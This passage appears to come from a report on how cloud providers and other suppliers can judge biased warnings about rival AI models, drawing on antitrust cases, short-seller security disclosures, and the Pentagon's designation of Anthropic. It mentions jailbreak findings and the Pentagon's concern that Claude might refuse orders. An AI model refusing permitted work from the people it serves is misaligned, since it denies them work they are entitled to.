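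A competitor can hide evidence that the supplier is able to check, but can't easily fake it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that a decision-maker should then assume the worst about whatever is missing. If a competitor's email doesn't give the number of failed attempts, the supplier should assume that there were many. Milgrom and John Roberts added in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that a decision-maker can sometimes learn the truth from two biased parties if their interests conflict and each can produce evidence, which is another reason to let the developer reply. However, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found in laboratory experiments that people are not suspicious enough of missing information.

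A competitor's warning can be much weaker evidence than a test by the supplier's own engineers. Suppose a supplier thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a certain dangerous weakness, and a competitor would send a warning 90% of the time if the weakness were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. The warning alone raises the probability only to 1.5%. If the engineers then run the test from the earlier examples, which flags 90% of real dangers and 5% of harmless cases, a positive result raises it to 21%. The competitor's motive then barely matters, because most of the evidence comes from the engineers' test.

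A competitor can mislead a supplier with genuine results by choosing which ones to send. If it ran a test with a 5% false-positive rate on 100 harmless techniques, it would get five false positives on average and have a 99.4% chance of getting at least one. The supplier should therefore run the test again itself, not just inspect the competitor's logs. If the errors are random, a false positive has only a 5% chance of appearing again.

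### Two security findings that short sellers used

A short seller borrows a company's shares and sells them, then profits if bad news lets it buy them back for less. In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters shorted St. Jude Medical, which made pacemakers, and then published claims that attackers could disable the devices or drain their batteries. The research came from MedSec, a small security company that would share in the profits and hadn't warned St. Jude first. St. Jude's shares fell about 5% that day, and it sued both companies.

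Some of the evidence was weak. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that error messages presented as signs of a crash could equally have come from a working device that wasn't properly connected. But in January 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed that an intruder could tamper with St. Jude's home transmitter and use it to drain an implanted device's battery or deliver inappropriate shocks. That August the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers.

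St. Jude also had an interest in denying the claims. In April 2017 the FDA sent a warning letter to Abbott, which had since bought the company. The FDA said St. Jude had failed to take proper account of a security assessment it had commissioned in 2014.

Muddy Waters was right about the weakness but probably wrong about its consequences. It had predicted that St. Jude might lose almost half its revenue for about two years while it fixed its products. The FDA told patients to keep using the devices because the benefits outweighed the risk, and it knew of no patient harmed by an attacker. A hospital that stopped implanting the pacemakers because of the first report might have done more harm than the flaw did.

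On 13 March 2018 an Israeli company, CTS Labs, announced 13 security flaws in processors made by AMD, after giving the chipmaker less than a day's notice. CTS Labs disclosed that it might have a financial interest in the companies it wrote about. Within hours the short seller Viceroy Research declared AMD's shares worthless and predicted bankruptcy.

CTS had paid another security firm, Trail of Bits, to check its work. A week later, AMD confirmed the flaws and promised fixes within weeks. But an attacker needed administrator access to a computer to use any of them, and someone with that access can already do almost anything on it. The flaws did add a little to what an attacker could do, because they made it easier to hide and to keep access after a reinstallation. AMD's shares barely moved, so it is unclear whether anyone made money.

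In both cases the flaws were real, but the short sellers exaggerated the damage. A supplier that ignored every warning from someone who stood to gain would have missed the pacemaker weakness. Trusting Viceroy's estimate of the loss would have led a supplier to stop buying AMD's chips without good reason. These cases can't show how often such warnings are right, since they are famous partly because the flaws proved real.

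### How a competitor used the boiler code

Anyone with the right equipment could test the pacemakers and processors. A warning from a respected safety body is harder to challenge, because customers rely on the body's reputation and may never see any evidence.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers. The code was advisory, but 46 states had adopted it when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982). It required a boiler to have a device that shuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, since a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 it lost an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, to a newer company, Hydrolevel. Hydrolevel's device cut off the fuel after a short delay, so that bubbles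 and surges wouldn't trigger it by mistake.

*Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (Hoke, 2011) reports that John James, an M&M vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues then met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurer. Together they planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and another M&M executive signed it.

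ASME passed the letter to Hardin, unaware that he had helped to draft it. Its rules let him reply without consulting the rest of the subcommittee as long as the reply was "unofficial". He wrote that a time delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. ASME sent the reply on its letterhead, signed by a staff member, and M&M's salesmen used it to suggest to customers that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe.

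Hydrolevel found out months later and demanded a correction. ASME then explained that a time delay was acceptable if the device still cut off the fuel before the water fell too low. But many customers still believed the first letter. James revealed his part in the letter at a Senate hearing a few years later. Hydrolevel sued, but went bankrupt before the trial.

M&M settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000. ASME refused to settle because it had not authorised its volunteers' actions and had gained nothing from them. The U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three, because James and Hardin had appeared to act with its authority. The court reasoned that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse, and that a more lenient rule would reward it for not knowing what its volunteers were doing. Hoke puts the eventual judgment at $4.5 million.

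An AI certifier would face the same risk. If an Amazon employee graded a jailbreak of Claude for a certifier and slanted the result, the certifier could have to pay for the damage to Anthropic even if its directors knew nothing about it. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale raises a similar concern because competing companies are drafting it together. The danger would be greatest with quick, informal opinions on particular products, such as the letter M&M got.

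Hydrolevel's experience also shows that a correction can come too late. ASME's second letter was accurate, but by then customers already doubted the product. If a cloud provider suspends a model over a competitor's warning, hospitals may likewise not return to the model after the provider lifts the suspension.

### The gas companies and the ceramic burner

Hydrolevel's customers could ignore ASME's letter, but Radiant Burners, an Illinois manufacturer, claimed that its customers could not use its product because local gas companies refused to supply gas for it.

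Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. According to its complaint, summarised in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1961), it twice submitted the burner to the American Gas Association for a seal of approval and failed to get one both times. It said the burner was safer and more efficient than approved models and just as durable, and that the association's tests were not objective, because competing burner makers influenced them. Two gas distributors that belonged to the association then refused to supply gas for burners without the seal.

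Two lower courts threw out the case. The appeals court said that Radiant Burners had to show harm to the public as well as to itself, for example that buyers had lost a better product. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that if the gas companies had conspired as alleged, nobody could use the burner however good it was, and that antitrust law forbids that kind of restraint.

The court decided only that the company could bring its claim, not that the tests were biased, that the burner was safe or that anyone had conspired. The case is still a close parallel for AI suppliers, because a model is as useless without computing power as a burner is without gas. If the three largest cloud providers agreed to refuse any developer that lacked a certificate, and their own AI divisions helped to set the test, a developer they refused could make almost the same complaint.

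### The law on joint refusals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It usually does not cover a company that decides alone whom to serve, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), although a monopolist has less freedom to refuse customers. If Google and Microsoft both suspended the same developer after reading a report from the UK AI Security Institute, that alone would not prove an agreement, but an email in which one offered to suspend the developer if the other did might prove one.

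Courts condemn some joint refusals without considering the companies' reasons. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) limits that treatment mainly to companies that have market power or control something a competitor needs. In other cases, courts weigh the effects on competition. Very few companies can supply enough computing power for a frontier training run, so a court could condemn a joint refusal by large cloud providers without considering their reasons.

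Public safety is not an automatic defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their society could forbid competitive bidding because it would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. Cloud providers would have a better case if they agreed on how to test models instead of agreeing to refuse a named customer.

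Lawyers disagree about how antitrust law applies to AI. After Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for developers to slow down together, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said that antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, replied that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports both views. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit, filed soon afterwards, claiming that the four companies coordinated a slowdown at their subscribers' expense.

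A defendant that loses an antitrust case pays three times the damage, and each participant can be liable for the full amount. If three cloud providers jointly suspended a developer and cost it $400 million, the developer could claim $1.2 billion from any one of them. Contract terms that exclude lost profits might not protect the providers, since courts are reluctant to enforce advance waivers of antitrust claims. A provider that suspended the developer alone, under a contract that allowed suspension, might owe nothing.

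The McCarran-Ferguson Act partly exempts insurers from federal antitrust law by leaving much of the insurance business to state law, but it doesn't protect boycotts. Insurers could probably share data on AI losses and, in some states, agree on standard exclusions. They would face serious legal risk if they agreed to deny a developer fire insurance until it withdrew a model, because they would be refusing coverage unrelated to the risk in dispute.

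An agreement can also make companies too lenient. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust fumes better than the law required. If cloud providers agreed that none of them would act on a jailbreak rated below CJS-3, a provider that acted at a lower rating would violate the agreement. Suppliers should therefore treat a shared threshold as a minimum standard, with each free to act at lower ratings.

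### Why it is safer to tell officials

Antitrust law gives companies far more freedom to ask the government to act. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had secretly paid for a publicity campaign to win laws that would hurt truckers. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid this, even if the railroads wanted to destroy their competitors. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court applied the same rule to companies and a union that had lobbied the Secretary of Labor.

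The Noerr-Pennington doctrine would probably protect an executive who told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak of a rival's model, as Amazon's chief executive reportedly did with Fable 5. It would probably also have protected Amazon and the other companies that called officials that week, even if they had planned their calls together. If it did, the developer couldn't recover from them any losses caused by a resulting government order. The doctrine would not have covered an agreement among the same companies to suspend Fable 5 from their own services.

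The protection has several limits:

- It doesn't cover a sham, such as a baseless complaint that a company files only to burden a rival with the investigation.
- Courts tolerate misleading claims in political lobbying but may not protect deliberate lies in formal proceedings. An agency's decision on a single model falls somewhere between the two.
- It doesn't cover a boycott meant to force the government's hand, as lawyers in Washington learned when they jointly refused court-appointed cases to get higher fees (*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*, 1990).
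- It generally doesn't cover private standards bodies, even when governments adopt their codes.

The Supreme Court settled the last point in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The association's members had no duty to the public like that of legislators, and many had a financial interest in the result.

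The law therefore gives a supplier two reasons to call officials instead of acting with other companies. The supplier is less likely to be sued, and the government bears responsibility for what follows. But a competitor that knows it won't be penalized for exaggerating can send many warnings, and Crawford and Sobel's analysis implies that officials should believe few of them without evidence.

Suppliers can reduce the legal risk of cooperation by sharing the finding but deciding separately how to respond. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a 2014 joint statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers the statement a useful model but doubts that it covers agreements about output or release dates. Three cloud providers could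 therefore share a jailbreak's prompts and test results without telling each other what they plan to do about the developer's account.

AI companies have asked for more antitrust protection, and officials have been unreceptive. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. The department also has a procedure for reviewing planned conduct. Suppliers could use it to ask whether they may jointly fund a laboratory if each decides for itself how to respond to the results.

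Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that existing statutory safe harbours, including one for joint research, give only partial protection. A broad new exemption would be risky because it would remove the remedy that Radiant Burners used. An exemption only for exchanging test results would do less damage and may be all that suppliers need.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government in a dispute with a developer can try to involve the developer's suppliers. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which wanted permission to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain.

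Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have forced Amazon and Google to stop renting Anthropic computing power. His formal determination of 3 March, made under two procurement statutes, was narrower. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

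Anthropic's largest suppliers followed the formal restriction rather than the announcement. Within days, Microsoft, Google and Amazon each said that Claude would remain available to their customers for work unconnected with the Pentagon. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. All three have large government contracts, so they took some risk. They had also invested heavily in Anthropic, which gave them a reason to read the order narrowly, but its text supported that reading.

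In August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under one statute, which covers only sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. That statute covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. It accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but said the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute required hostile or deceptive conduct.

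In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court's record made a rehearing likely.

A cloud provider can learn almost nothing from the designation about whether Claude endangers the public. The Pentagon objected that the model might refuse an order, whereas most findings about AI models concern things a model should have refused to do. An insurer might reasonably worry about Anthropic's lost revenue, but would have no reason to treat the designation as evidence of a dangerous capability.

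The ruling could make suppliers more cautious about restricting developers. National Law Review argues that the ruling would let the government designate a software company merely because the company can cut off customers who don't pay. If so, a cloud provider that suspended a model the Pentagon relied on might be designated too. Such a provider has an interest in keeping officials happy, and it should declare that interest as it would any other.

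A supplier that receives an official warning should ask when the tests behind it were done, because evidence that officials gathered before their decision is less likely to be a pretext. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and supplied reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Hegseth's formal determination came four days after his announcement. The majority still found ample support for the determination.

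Suppliers don't have to obey informal pressure from officials. In 2015 the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop processing payments for Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for sex. Both stopped within days. A federal appeals court ordered the sheriff to end his campaign (*Backpage v. Dart*, 2015), applying the rule against official coercion that the Supreme Court later confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo*. The appeals court didn't need to decide whether Backpage was harmless. Officials may still share evidence with suppliers and try to persuade them.

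### Which remedies work

Every sender should declare its interests, which takes little effort. These include investments, competing products and anyone who helped to prepare the warning. A form limited to shareholdings might not have revealed Hardin's connection to M&M, because the insurer's owner bought M&M only after Hardin had helped with the letter.

But declarations can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid to produce high estimates suggested about $20, and about $24 if they had to disclose how they were paid. The estimators didn't discount the advice enough to offset this. The advisers may have felt entitled to exaggerate once they had given a warning. A supplier that reads a rival's declaration should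 therefore examine the evidence more closely instead of just discounting the claim a little.

Recusal goes further by keeping people with a stake in the outcome out of the decision. It would have stopped Hardin from answering the letter he helped to write. It is hard to apply fully among AI companies because most of the best-qualified testers work for developers or their investors. Competitors should be able to submit evidence but not grade it. At a cloud provider, the people who decide whether to suspend a developer should not work on the provider's own models or manage its stake in that developer. The chief executive is still responsible for both businesses, so an outside reviewer should approve any expensive restriction on a rival, and any decision not to restrict an investee's model after a serious finding.

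A supplier can quickly check whether a warning is selective by running the same test on other models, including the sender's own. If Google reports a jailbreak of Claude that works equally well on Gemini, the finding may be real, but it is no reason to restrict only Anthropic. The sender should not choose the comparison models or the tasks. If every model has the same serious weakness, the supplier will have to decide whether to block the technique on all of them.

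Independent replication is the most direct way to deal with a sender's bias, because the result doesn't depend on the sender's honesty. It can be reliable even when an interested party pays for it. CTS paid Trail of Bits, which still reported correctly that the AMD flaws were real, and AMD could check the same code. Replication is less useful when a warning exaggerates the consequences of a flaw. A laboratory could have confirmed all 13 flaws without learning that Viceroy's prediction that AMD would go bankrupt was absurd, so someone also has to examine the claimed losses.

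Penalties for knowing falsehood are worth having, but they would apply to few of the people described here. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal official is already a crime, but Hardin's letter was misleading more than plainly false, and Viceroy could call its valuation an opinion. As with abusive takedown notices, penalties should apply to invented evidence, not honest mistakes.

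Even for outright lies, a penalty deters only if someone is likely to discover them. If a competitor expects to gain $100 million from forged logs and has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $1 billion to make the forgery unprofitable. If replicating the result raises that chance to 90%, a penalty of about $111 million is enough. A supplier can raise the chance of detection by testing every competitor's claim before acting on it, whereas larger penalties would need new legislation or a contract the competitor had agreed to.
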